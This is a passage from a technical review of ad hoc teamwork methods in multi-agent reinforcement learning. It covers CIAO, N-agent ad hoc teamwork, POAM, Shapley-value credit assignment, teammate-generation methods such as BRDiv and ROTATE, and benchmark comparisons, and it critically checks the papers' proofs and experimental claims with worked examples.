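The restriction comes from dividing the value among the agents. In the OSBG, the value belongs to the ad hoc agent alone, so the ordinary Bellman equation holds regardless of which teammates arrive, as long as the agent accounts for who is present. GPL's training target already follows this equation. Wang and colleagues consider that target an acceptable approximation because teammates seldom arrive. Under their theory, the exact method would discard every training step on which the team grows.

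Discarding those steps could do harm. For example, a lone robot whose training data contained no arrivals would never learn that waiting for a helper can be worthwhile. In the experiments, discarding the steps made little difference, perhaps because the ad hoc agent's actions did not affect arrivals.

The proof also does not cover the neural networks in the experiments. It assumes exact values for every state and joint action, and known transition probabilities and teammate policies. The networks estimate the teammates' policies and can represent only sums of individual and pairwise terms. As the locked store shows, a single Bellman update can turn such a sum into values the networks cannot represent.

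### How CIAO changes GPL

The resulting algorithm is called CIAO, for "Cooperative game theory Inspired Ad hoc teamwork in Open teams". It keeps GPL's type vectors and its predictions of teammates' actions but restricts the value terms. CIAO-C uses the complete graph and CIAO-S uses the star:

| | GPL | CIAO-C | CIAO-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs** | All | All | Only those with the ad hoc agent |
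| **Pairwise terms** | Any value | Not negative | Not negative |
| **Individual terms** | Any value | Not negative | Not negative |
| **Added to the loss** | Nothing | λ · Σ_j ½(Qᵢ − Q_j)² | λ · ½(Qᵢ − Σ_j Q_j)² |

In the last row, i is the ad hoc agent, j runs over its teammates, and λ is 0.5. The added penalties come from requiring the graph to be symmetric. In CIAO-C, full symmetry would mean that Qᵢ(aᵢ) equals Q_j(a_j) for every pair of actions. The individual terms would then be the same for all actions and could not help the agent choose. The penalty encourages this equality but does not enforce it, and the pairwise terms can take over much of the individual terms' role.

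Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not determine the sign of the individual terms. They argue that an agent with a negative value on its own would prefer to disappear, which they consider absurd. But in Wolfpack, a hunter alone next to the prey loses 0.5.

They suggest adding a constant to all rewards so that none are negative, and state that this does not change the goal. That is true if the task never ends, but otherwise the constant can reward an agent for delaying. With a constant of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could finish the task now for a reward of 1 would get 1.5 for finishing and 50 for never finishing.

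### Experiments and ablations

Wang and colleagues trained each method five times, for 16 million steps in foraging and 12.8 million in Wolfpack, and reported the scores as learning curves. In tests with up to five and up to nine agents, CIAO-C did better than GPL in most cases. CIAO-S tended to do better than CIAO-C in smaller teams and worse in larger ones. In teams of at most three, all methods did about equally well in foraging, but CIAO-S was clearly ahead in Wolfpack. CIAO-S also did better than CIAO-C when most or all of the test teammates were of unfamiliar types.

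They suggest that the complete graph helps in large teams because the ad hoc agent has to influence some teammates through others. But the terms for pairs of teammates do not affect which action the agent chooses, so they can help only indirectly, during training.

They also tested versions of CIAO with one part changed:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairwise terms forced to be negative | Much worse in the main tests |
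| Individual terms forced to be zero or negative, or left free | Generally worse in the main tests |
| No symmetry penalty | No consistent effect in foraging |
| Training steps with a growing team discarded | About the same |

Some of these results changed when the researchers removed the one teammate type in foraging that was trained with reinforcement learning. Non-negative pairwise terms then no longer gave CIAO-C the expected advantage in teams of up to three or five. Leaving the individual terms unconstrained gave satisfactory but less stable results.

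Wang and colleagues say the failure of negative pairwise terms confirms their theory. This is a weak test, because both games reward agents for acting together and negative terms make that reward hard to represent. A better comparison would have left the pairwise terms free and kept everything else in CIAO the same. GPL leaves them free but also lacks the penalty and the restriction on individual terms, so CIAO's advantage over GPL could come from any of the three changes.

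## What if the designer controls several team members?

GPL and CIAO each train a single ad hoc agent. But a company that makes warehouse robots may have several of them on one team. These robots can train with each other, even though they cannot train with the rest of the team. Caroline Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, turned this situation into a formal problem. (Jianhong Wang, the first author of the CIAO paper, is a different researcher, whose later work also appears below.)

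In their example, lifting a box takes three robots, and companies A and B both have robots in the warehouse. Company A can train its own robots but must prepare them for teams that include one or two of B's. Brafman and Tennenholtz had already divided agents into controllable and uncontrollable. Agmon and Stone had studied several coordinated leaders, but those leaders knew how their teammates chose their actions. In N-agent ad hoc teamwork (NAHT), the controlled agents have to find out how their teammates choose actions.

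### How NAHT draws a team

A NAHT problem has a pool C of controlled agents, whose policies depend on trainable parameters θ, and a pool U of uncontrolled agents, who do not work against the team. Each episode starts with a sampling procedure X, which the designer cannot influence. It picks the number N of controlled agents in a team of M, then draws N agents from C and the other M − N from U.

The team then faces a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent receives only its own observations and chooses actions based on its own history, and all agents share one reward r. The designer looks for the parameters that achieve

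max over θ of E[Σ_t γ^t · r_t]

where the expectation covers the teams that X may draw as well as the course of the episode.

If N is always 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork with a common payoff. If N equals M, the team has no strangers and the problem becomes standard cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. The paper's sampling rule excludes the second case because it requires N to be smaller than M.

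Caroline Wang and colleagues call the system open because the mix of agents varies, but it varies only between episodes, unlike in the open stochastic Bayesian game. In their experiments, the team's size also stays the same for each task. Some tests are StarCraft battles, where a unit that dies formally stays on the team but takes no further action. The controlled agents therefore need to recognise only one set of teammates per episode and never plan for new arrivals.

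### Why copies of one ad hoc agent are not enough

Wang and colleagues use a small game to show the problem with training one ad hoc agent and installing it in every robot the designer controls. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3.

If the designer controls one agent, either choice wins with probability 4/9, so training could produce any policy. Choosing 1 wins if both teammates choose 0 (2/3 × 2/3), and choosing 0 wins if exactly one teammate chooses 1 (2 × 1/3 × 2/3).

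Now suppose the designer controls two agents, and each independently chooses 1 with the same probability p. The team wins with probability (1 − p)(1/3 + p). This probability is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 4/9, and falls to 0 if both agents always choose 1. Two agents with different roles can do better. If one always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, the team wins whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which happens with probability 2/3.

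In a version with 25 rounds and 3 points per win, agents trained together scored 48.9 on average, close to the maximum of 50. Copies of an agent trained as the only controlled team member scored 22.5. Copies with a memory could in principle assign roles during play by repeating their choices as soon as they happened to differ, but an agent that never trains with a copy of itself gets no incentive to learn this.

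### POAM

The first algorithm for NAHT is Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM). All controlled agents use the same neural networks, with an ID number as an extra input so that they can behave differently. They do not communicate. POAM has three parts:

- An encoder compresses an agent's own history into a vector that describes the rest of the team. During training, two decoders use this vector to predict what every other agent observes and does.
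- A policy network chooses an action based on the agent's own observations and the vector.
- A value network, or critic, estimates the expected future reward. Training uses this estimate as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected.

GPL keeps a separate vector for each teammate, whereas a POAM agent has one vector for the whole team. The encoder and decoders learn by reducing

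‖predicted observations − actual observations‖² − log(probability given to the actual actions)

The critic learns from the experience of all agents, including the uncontrolled ones. Those agents are competent from the start, so they reach good situations that untrained agents rarely see. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' experience, because its learning rule is unreliable when other policies chose the actions.

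Wang and colleagues tested POAM on five tasks. In a predator–prey game from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), three predators earn a reward of 1 on every step in which at least two of them touch the prey. The other four tasks come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). In three of them, 5, 8 or 10 marines fight 6, 9 or 11 marines, respectively, and in the fourth, three stalkers fight five zealots. The uncontrolled teammates came from five teams, each trained with a different algorithm.

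These teams had developed different conventions. Predators trained with the QMIX algorithm scored 23.3 with their own teammates but only 4.4 on average in mixed teams. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where mixing teams lowered the score, and they dropped several others.

In the predator–prey game and the two smaller StarCraft battles, POAM reached a higher final score than the same method without the team vector. In the two larger battles, POAM learned faster but ended at about the same level. There was less to gain from recognising teammates in the ten-marine battle, where teams trained with the algorithm VDN scored 19.9 out of 20 on their own and still averaged 18.1 in mixed teams.

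An ad hoc agent trained alone did about as well as POAM when it was the only controlled agent, but worse when the team included several copies of it. Both POAM and the version without the vector scored lower with teammates from new training runs, though POAM still did clearly better in the same three tasks.

### Sharing more information

A follow-up paper, *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Caroline Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), replaced POAM's separate decisions with a joint one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, takes the histories of all controlled agents as input and selects their actions one at a time. Each action can depend on those already selected, so in the game with 0s and 1s, the second agent could choose 0 because the first had chosen 1.

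In the battle between stalkers and zealots, this method outscored an improved version of POAM with all five types of teammate and learned in less than half the time. Its agents also pool their observations while they play, an advantage unrelated to the method's architecture. POAM's agents cannot pool theirs, even in the improved version, where only the critic sees all the controlled agents' observations.

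McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the critic the histories of the uncontrolled agents, but only during training. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its teammate is strong or weak, and both are equally likely. The team's expected return is 9 with a strong teammate and 3 with a weak one, and one action adds 1 in either case. A critic given only the controlled agents' histories predicts 6, so the action appears to gain 4 with a strong teammate and lose 2 with a weak one. A critic also given the teammate's history predicts 9 or 3, so the action always shows its true gain of 1.

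McAlinden and colleagues prove that, with accurate critics, both estimates are correct on average. If both critics use the same estimate of the return, the better-informed one gives less variable results when

Corr(Q, V) > σ_V / (2σ_Q)

where Q is the value of the chosen action, V is the value of the situation, and the correlation and the standard deviations σ are taken over the teammates' possible histories. In their tests, the better-informed critic did as well as the other or better.

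### The Shapley value

A common reward does not show how much each agent contributed to it. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, who also introduced stochastic games, proposed a way to divide a group's earnings. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are controlled and robot 3 is not. The table shows what each possible group, or coalition, could earn by itself:

| Coalition | Earnings | Weight k |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 | 2 |
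| Robot 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robots 1 and 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Robot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Robots 1 and 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Robots 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 15 | 3 |

Each robot receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the team over all the orders in which the robots could join. Robot 1 adds 2 if it joins first, 4 if only robot 2 is there, 6 if only robot 3 is there, and 11 if it joins last. Its average over the six possible orders is (2 × 2 + 4 + 6 + 2 × 11)/6 = 6. Robot 2 receives 4 and robot 3 receives 5.

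The weights in the last column give a quicker way to compute the Shapley values. A coalition's weight is what it earns minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Robots 1 and 2 earn 5 together but 2 and 1 alone, so their joint weight is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Each weight is split equally among the coalition's members, and a robot's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. For robot 1, this is 2 + 2/2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

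The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Additivity: an agent's share of two games added together is the sum of its shares of each. Linearity extends this to weighted sums of games.
- Dummy player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

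Without the last axiom, the rule is no longer unique. Giving each robot 5 satisfies the other three.

Alternatively, the Banzhaf index averages an agent's contribution over all coalitions of the other agents, weighting each coalition equally. It gives the robots 5.75, 3.75 and 4.75. These add up to 14.25 instead of 15, so the index is not efficient.

### Splitting the team's value by coalition

Jianhong Wang and colleagues applied these ideas to NAHT in *Shapley Machine*, the 2025 paper mentioned in the first section, and revised the theory in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026). These two papers are about how to divide the value of a team that is already together, whereas CIAO used affinities to describe whether agents would want to stay together.

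In each state s, they write the team's value as the sum of the coalition weights and split it into two parts:

v_s = Σ k_C over coalitions of controlled agents + Σ k_C over all other coalitions

They call the first part internal cooperation and the second external teamwork. In the example, three of the seven coalitions are internal (robot 1, robot 2, and the two together), and their weights total 5. The four coalitions that include robot 3 contribute the other 10. An algorithm that considered only the controlled robots would ignore two thirds of the team's value. If the designer controls every agent, the external part disappears.

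This formula holds for any set of earnings, so it predicts nothing by itself. The agents also cannot measure the weights during training, because every episode has a full team and they never see what a smaller coalition would earn.

Jianhong Wang and colleagues require all weights to be positive. They argue that no weight can be negative if two separate coalitions never earn less by merging. This is false for three agents. Suppose a single agent earns nothing, and any two or all three agents together earn 1. Merging never reduces earnings, but the weight of the full team is 1 − 3 = −2. The predator–prey test has this structure on each step, apart from a small term for distance, because two predators earn as much as three.

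### From axioms to an algorithm

Jianhong Wang and colleagues design the learning algorithm to satisfy the axioms and conclude that the values it learns must be Shapley values. They do not calculate these values from coalition earnings.

Efficiency leads to reward shaping, which means changing the reward that an agent learns from. If the agents' individual values V_j add up to the team's value, agent i's share of a reward R is whatever the others leave:

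R_i = R − Σ_{j≠i} [V_j(s) − γ · V_j(s′)]

Suppose the values of robots 2 and 3 stay at 10 and 5 from one step to the next, and γ is 0.9. If the reward is 3, robots 2 and 3 account for 1 and 0.5 of it, which leaves 1.5 for robot 1. The algorithm also has an "efficiency loss" that penalises any difference between the sum of the individual values and the team's estimated return. To estimate a value for an uncontrolled agent, it uses the shared value network with the ID of a controlled agent that is not on the team.

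These equations determine only the total, so in the example any three values that add up to 15 would satisfy them. In practice, the researchers multiply the subtracted sum by 0.01 or less to stabilise training. If the values are exact and we ignore the rescaling of rewards, a factor of 0.01 gives every robot a value of 15/1.02, or about 14.7, whatever it contributes, for a total of about 44 instead of 15. The efficiency loss pulls the total down, but its weight is at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary value loss.

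Linearity leads to multi-step returns. An n-step return adds the rewards from the next n steps to the discounted value of the state that follows:

G_n = R_t + γ · R_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) · R_{t+n−1} + γ^n · v(s_{t+n})

If v is exact, every such return has the same expected value, whatever its length. Jianhong Wang and colleagues also define a simple game for each coalition. The game gives the team's full value to any group that contains the coalition and nothing to other groups. The full team contains every coalition, so it gets 15 in all seven games. By linearity, an agent's value is a weighted sum of its shares in these games. Wang and colleagues then replace the seven games with seven returns, of lengths 1 to 7. The result has the form of truncated TD(λ), a standard method that averages returns up to a maximum length.

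The matching of coalitions to return lengths is a choice, not a theorem. All seven games have the same value for the full team, so any other matching would fit equally well. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* gives longer returns to larger coalitions because estimates for both should have higher variance. The paper proves this for returns if prediction errors at different steps are not negatively correlated. For coalitions, the paper assumes higher variance, with support from an experiment in which results varied more when training included more combinations of teammates. Even if both variances increase, that does not tie a particular coalition to a particular length. In the 2025 version, coalitions of the same size shared a length, so a team of three would have needed only three lengths, although the experiments already used seven.

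The weights are also chosen for convenience. The algorithm uses the usual TD(λ) weights, which depend only on λ. With λ = 0.85 and seven lengths, they are about 0.15, 0.13, 0.11, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.38. If these were really the coalitions' relative weights, robot 1 would get 36% of the team's value and robot 3 31%, only because of how the robots are numbered.

Renumbering the agents should only renumber their values, and this symmetry determines the form of the value functions. POAM comes close to satisfying it because all agents share one value network. But the network also receives each agent's ID, so it can give different values to two interchangeable agents.

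The 2026 paper states as a theorem that an algorithm with these three properties learns the Shapley value. It assumes that the coalition games already satisfy the dummy player axiom. However, the axiom is a condition on how the value is divided, and nothing in the algorithm enforces it. An equal division would also satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf Machines

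The Shapley Machine adds the shaped rewards, the efficiency loss and the truncated returns to an existing algorithm. The Banzhaf Machine drops the efficiency axiom, so every agent learns from the full team reward, and the truncated returns are the only addition to the existing algorithm. Its name is imprecise, because in the example it would give each robot a value of 15, not its Banzhaf index. Jianhong Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other rules also satisfy the two remaining axioms.

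The 2025 experiments used the same five tasks as those of Caroline Wang and colleagues. The Shapley Machine based on POAM did better than POAM in the three tasks with small teams and about as well in the battles with eight and ten marines.

The 2026 experiments also included versions based on IPPO, which is essentially POAM without the team vector. For each task and each base algorithm, either the Shapley Machine or the Banzhaf Machine had the best results, although in the two largest battles the Banzhaf Machine was identical to the base algorithm. Whether efficiency helped depended on the test:

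| Test | Effect of dropping efficiency |
|---|---|
| Familiar teammates | Usually worse, sometimes only slightly; about equal in two small tasks with IPPO, and better with IPPO and ten marines |
| Teammates from new training runs | Worse with POAM in every task except the battle with ten marines; about equal with IPPO |
| Teammates trained with new algorithms | About equal or better in most tasks with POAM; better overall with IPPO |

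With ten marines, each agent's shaped reward depends on estimates for nine others, and the researchers suggest that the errors add up. Limiting how fast the value estimates could change made training more stable with POAM but did not solve the problem with IPPO.

The theory also predicts how many return lengths to use: one for each coalition, or 7 for three agents and 31 for five. The researchers tested several numbers and found that these worked well, but they acknowledge that others may be better. With λ = 0.85, using 70 lengths instead of 31 made almost no difference, because the weights beyond 31 are close to zero. For eight and ten marines, the paper gives 127 and 511 coalitions, but the correct numbers are 255 and 1,023. These are far above the episode lengths of 120 and 150 steps, which the researchers used instead.

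In 2025, truncated returns alone, without shaped rewards or the efficiency loss, beat POAM in the three smaller tasks. Shorter returns usually have lower variance in any reinforcement learning problem, so this part of the improvement may be unrelated to coalitions.

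## Where do the modelled teammate types come from, and does modelling them help?

A stochastic Bayesian game (SBG) takes the teammates' types as given, and N-agent ad hoc teamwork does the same with the pool of teammates. The designer of a working system has to build the types or the pool first. According to Mirsky and colleagues, an expert can write the teammates' policies, the designer can learn them from recorded behaviour, or reinforcement learning can produce them. Methods that use a set of types usually assume that every new teammate will behave like one of them.

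Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is a simple automatic method that trains many teams independently from different random starting points and saves copies of their members at several stages of training. The ad hoc agent then practises with these copies, which range from beginners to experts. This prepares the agent for teammates that ordinary training would produce, but separate training runs may produce teammates that behave similarly.

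### Teammates that need different responses

One remedy is to reward the generated teammates for behaving differently from each other. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) object in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* that many of the resulting differences are superficial, because the same best response suits all the teammates. In their example, two agents earn a reward by going to the same landmark. If the training teammates all go to landmark A by different routes, the agent learns to go to A and fails with a teammate that heads for landmark B. Similarly, in Table M1, a teammate that always plays b1 and one that always plays b2 never choose the same action, but a2 is the best response to both.

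Their method, BRDiv, trains K teammates together with K partners, one for each teammate. Let C_ij be the expected return when teammate i plays with the partner trained for teammate j. BRDiv maximises

Σ_i C_ii + Σ_{i≠j} (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ_{i≠j} (C_ii − C_ji)

The first sum is higher when each teammate does well with its own partner. The other two are higher when matched pairs outscore mismatched pairs by more. With two teammates and a reward of 1, the total is 2 if both go to landmark A by different routes, and 6 if each goes to a different landmark.

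BRDiv can also favour a less rewarding habit if it is new. One of the test games has four corners where the two agents can meet, two worth 1 and two worth 0.75. With three teammates, the formula gives 13.75 if each uses a different corner and 11 if two of them use the same better corner.

In the experiments, agents trained with BRDiv's teammates did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than agents whose training teammates differed only in their actions or routes. BRDiv requires each teammate to do well with its own partner, so it prepares agents less well for clumsy teammates.

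### Teammates the agent does badly with

BRDiv completes its set of teammates before the ad hoc agent starts to learn. Caroline Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, instead alternate between training the agent and generating a teammate that exposes its current weaknesses. They measure a weakness by cooperative regret:

regret = (return of the teammate with its best response) − (return of the teammate with the ad hoc agent)

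A low return alone would not do, because some teammates are so bad that nobody can score with them.

Maximising regret can still produce sabotage. Caroline Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. Once it stops in a narrow kitchen, no partner can finish a dish. The chef's best-response partner keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the chef looks competent from the start of the episode. A generator that measures regret only from the start can therefore increase regret by making the chef useless in situations that only the ad hoc agent reaches.

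ROTATE measures regret from all the states that either pair visits during training. It also rewards the teammate for the return that its best response could still achieve from those states. For a simpler objective measured only from the start, the researchers prove that a teammate with the highest possible score has a best-response return of at least

λ/(λ + 1) · R_max + 1/(λ + 1) · R_min

where λ is the weight on competence, R_max is the highest return any teammate could achieve with its best response, and R_min is the lowest return any teammate could achieve with the current agent. If these are 10 and 0, a weight of 4 guarantees a return of 8. ROTATE's own objective has a similar guarantee, averaged over the visited states.

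The ROTATE paper tests for sabotage in a five-step game where either agent can end the episode for a penalty of 1. When the generator measured regret only from the start of the game, the teammate it produced was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammate almost never did so.

ROTATE was tested on level-based foraging and five kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. It had the highest average score in every task except one kitchen, where each cook had everything needed to work alone. Training with more cooperative teammates did not always give better results. Higher weights on competence helped in foraging, but in one kitchen intermediate weights gave the best results with new teammates.

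ROTATE's theoretical objective is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, which is not always what a designer wants. Suppose two agents each take one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. Some teammates always take the first object and others always take the second. The agent can minimise its worst-case regret only by tossing a coin, which succeeds half the time with either type. If 90% of teammates take the first object, always taking the second succeeds 90% of the time. In practice, ROTATE gives the worst case less weight than its theoretical objective does, because the agent trains equally often with every teammate generated so far.

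Each method prepares the agent for different teammates:

| Training teammates | Teammates the agent should be ready for |
|---|---|
| Hand-written policies | Those that the expert foresaw |
| FCP | Products of ordinary training, at various levels of skill |
| BRDiv | Competent teammates that need one of the K responses |
| ROTATE | Competent teammates acting in good faith, including some whose habits the agent found difficult |

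### A comparison with equal training

*JAXAHT* (2026) introduces a software library for ad hoc teamwork and uses it to compare ten algorithms. Three train an agent with a given set of teammates, and the other seven generate the teammates. The library is fast enough for a large comparison. Training 300 copies of one agent took 126 minutes on a single graphics processor, while earlier software would have taken an estimated 202 hours.

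The researchers used two foraging grids, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. For most algorithms, they tried up to 140 settings on each task and chose the best using a separate set of teammates. Each generation method then had 195 million training steps, or 390 million in the harder kitchen, including the agent's own training. The three agent-training methods had 30 or 60 million. Every result is an average over five training runs.

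The test teammates included hand-written policies, policies trained by reinforcement learning and, in foraging and Overcooked, policies based on recorded human play. Some teammates are much weaker than others, so the score divides the team's return by the estimated return of the best response to that teammate.

No generation method was best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. CoMeDi resembles BRDiv but also trains its teammates to stay cooperative after a mismatched start. FCP's strong performance was surprising because its limitations had motivated many of the later methods. Earlier comparisons may have given the algorithms less equal training and tuning. The test suite may also favour FCP and CoMeDi, because some of its teammates were trained with CoMeDi or with IPPO, the algorithm that FCP uses, although they were not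 the same individuals used in training.

To measure the value of modelling teammates, the researchers compared the standard algorithm PPO with two methods that add a model of the teammate to it. LIAM learns to predict what the teammate sees and does, and MeLIBA is the method of Zintgraf and colleagues for learning approximate beliefs. All three agents had the same kind of memory and practised with teammates from FCP or CoMeDi:

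| Task | Effect of adding a teammate model |
|---|---|
| Foraging | Little or none |
| Overcooked | MeLIBA did much better than PPO; LIAM did better in one of the two kitchens |
| Small Hanabi | Both did markedly worse than PPO |

*JAXAHT* attributes the gains in Overcooked to roles. If one cook carries onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best response depends heavily on the teammate. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only three games, which differ in many other ways.

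### Best responses that are not the best

Some ad hoc agents in this comparison did better with a teammate than that teammate's supposed best response did. To find these best responses, the researchers had trained a PPO agent with each teammate for 10 million steps, tested every agent with every teammate, and kept the highest return for each teammate. For some hand-written foraging teammates, they could program the best partner directly.

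Apart from chance variation, no trained agent can do better than the true best response, so the highest return found is either correct or too low. *JAXAHT* suggests that ad hoc agents can transfer what they learned from other teammates, whereas an agent trained with one difficult teammate may rarely see a success to learn from. The ad hoc agents also trained for at least three times as many steps, which may explain part of the gap.

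Low estimates of the best-response return make an agent look better than it is. If an agent earns 7 with a teammate whose best response would earn 10, its score should be 0.7. An estimate of 8 raises the score to 0.875 and lowers the estimated regret from 3 to 1, so a method like ROTATE could overlook a weakness. Caroline Wang and colleagues found some errors in ROTATE's best responses but no consistent bias. For its own comparison, *JAXAHT* raised each estimate to the best return seen with that teammate. It also proposes starting the search for a best response from an agent that already cooperates well with many others.

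### Learning about a teammate from context

Another approach, called in-context reinforcement learning, trains a transformer to adapt from the history of play without changing its weights. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They used OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked in which cooks see only part of the kitchen and wrong deliveries lose points.

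They trained a separate PPO agent with each of 80 teammates and recorded how it improved. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to continue these records, so it should reproduce the improvement with a new teammate. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict an expert's action from the history. A third method, AMAGO, used the same data but learned to maximise the return. All the training teammates came from reinforcement learning, and the main tests used four families of hand-written teammates whose policies never changed. The average returns were:

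| Method | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| AD | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| DPT | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The agents also did not improve over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Longer histories, larger models and a different kind of memory made little difference. Showing the agents their teammates' actions had mixed effects. Jing and colleagues report that the failures also appeared with unfamiliar teammates trained by reinforcement learning, so the change to hand-written policies cannot be the only cause.

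The averages are weak evidence of adaptation, though, because the teammate largely determined the score in four of the six familiar kitchens. In those kitchens, the most capable family of teammates scored between 35 and 40 even with a partner that acted at random, and exactly 40 with AD or DPT. The two least capable families scored 0 with either method. Random play is a weak baseline for such teammates because it does not show how much a good partner could have added.

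The other two kitchens are more informative. In one, AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, both worse than random actions, which scored 0. In the other, AD averaged 5.5 and DPT 9.1, while random actions scored 0.2. The agents had therefore learned something useful about cooking in that kitchen, even though they did not adapt to their teammates during the test.

### When the teammates learn too

The test teammates in both of these benchmarks follow fixed policies. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, had earlier studied teams in which every agent keeps learning. They paired five algorithms in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. In 21 of these games, both players prefer the same outcome, which makes them the closest to teamwork. Players rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4, so 4 is the best possible payoff:

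| Algorithm | Models the other player's actions? | Average payoff | Matches with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | Yes | 3.99 | 99.2% |
| CJAL | Yes | 3.98 | 99.0% |
| Nash Q-learning | No | 3.98 | 99.4% |
| WoLF-PHC | No | 3.94 | 96.4% |
| Regret matching | No | 3.91 | 94.6% |

JAL and CJAL did slightly better than WoLF-PHC and regret matching. But Nash Q-learning did equally well while ignoring what the other player did. It learned both players' payoffs, played its part of an equilibrium and relied on the other player to adapt. An agent can therefore succeed with a learning teammate by acting predictably, without having to predict what the teammate will do, much like the leading agents in earlier sections.

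In the other 57 games, the average payoffs did not differ significantly. CJAL most often reached outcomes that no alternative could improve on for both players, but least often reached a Nash equilibrium. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that no algorithm was best overall and that the choice depends on which kind of solution the designer wants. In 500 random three-player games, the average payoffs again did not differ significantly.

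### A type can hide the individuals in it

An agent can recognise a teammate's type correctly and still respond badly. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, show that the response that looks best for a type may be the worst for every individual in it. One of their examples uses medical records in which "patient with kidney stones" is the type:

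| Recovered | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery has a higher recovery rate than closed surgery for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall, because it was the more common treatment for large stones, which are harder to treat. An agent that learned from the totals would recommend closed surgery to everyone.

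The same can happen in training if the agent's choice of policy depends on which individuals it meets. More records of the same kind do not help, because they contain the same imbalance. Xing and colleagues correct it by multiplying each result by

P(policy | type) / P(policy | type, individual)

Half of all the patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did. Each open-surgery patient with small stones therefore counts about twice (0.5/0.24), and each one with large stones counts about 0.65 times. The corrected recovery rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed surgery.

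One experiment in a pursuit game changed how often each training teammate appeared so that a worse policy looked better. This misled four existing methods, including LIAM and MeLIBA, but not the corrected method. Watching a new teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 raised the share of correct choices by about 10% for most of the existing methods, but they were still about 40% behind the corrected method.

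The correction requires data on which individual produced each result, and it assumes that nothing else affects both the choice of policy and the outcome. A designer who controls the training could avoid confounding by assigning policies to teammates at random. Confounding arises when a practical system treats several policies as one type. It does not arise in the formal SBG, where a type fixes the teammate's whole policy.

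### Teammates with other goals

Most training sets also include only teammates worth cooperating with. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) changes the game with four corners so that each corner is worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others. The agents must still meet at a corner to earn this reward, but either can earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. If the ad hoc agent values only one corner and its teammate goes there with probability p, going there earns the agent p on average, so it should do so if p is above 0.2.

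The agents see a noisy signal of each other's goals. All the methods did considerably worse when the agents' goals did not overlap than when they shared goals, and PPO chose the right cell less than 30% of the time. It usually went to a corner and waited for a teammate that had no reason to come. Two methods with teammate models, including LIAM, made the same mistake. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did better with GRILL, which learns separately which goal to pursue and how to reach it.

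They also measured how much GRILL gains in foraging from a component like LIAM's that predicts the teammate's actions:

| Signal of the teammate's goals | Gain in average return |
|---|---|
| Slightly noisy (variance 0.05) | 5.5% |
| Very noisy (variance 1) | 95.2% |
| None | 142.6% |

The model is therefore most useful when the agent has to infer the teammate's goals from its behaviour. But this component also gives GRILL a memory. Without it, GRILL chooses its goal from the current observation alone, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of remembering from that of predicting.

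### What do the weak gains count against?

In the formal models, identifying a teammate helps only if the possible teammates call for different responses. In table M1, suppose the teammate always plays either b0 or b2, with equal probability. An agent that doesn't know which action the teammate plays should choose a2 and earns 20 on average, whereas an agent that knows earns 32.5 on average. If the teammate instead plays either b1 or b2, a2 is best in both cases and the agent gains nothing by knowing. A small gain from identifying teammates in an experiment is therefore evidence against the models only if the test teammates clearly need different responses.

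Each teammate in *JAXAHT* generally did best with the partner trained for it, so an agent could gain by identifying its teammate. But some partners also did well with other teammates, especially those of the same kind as the one they were trained for.

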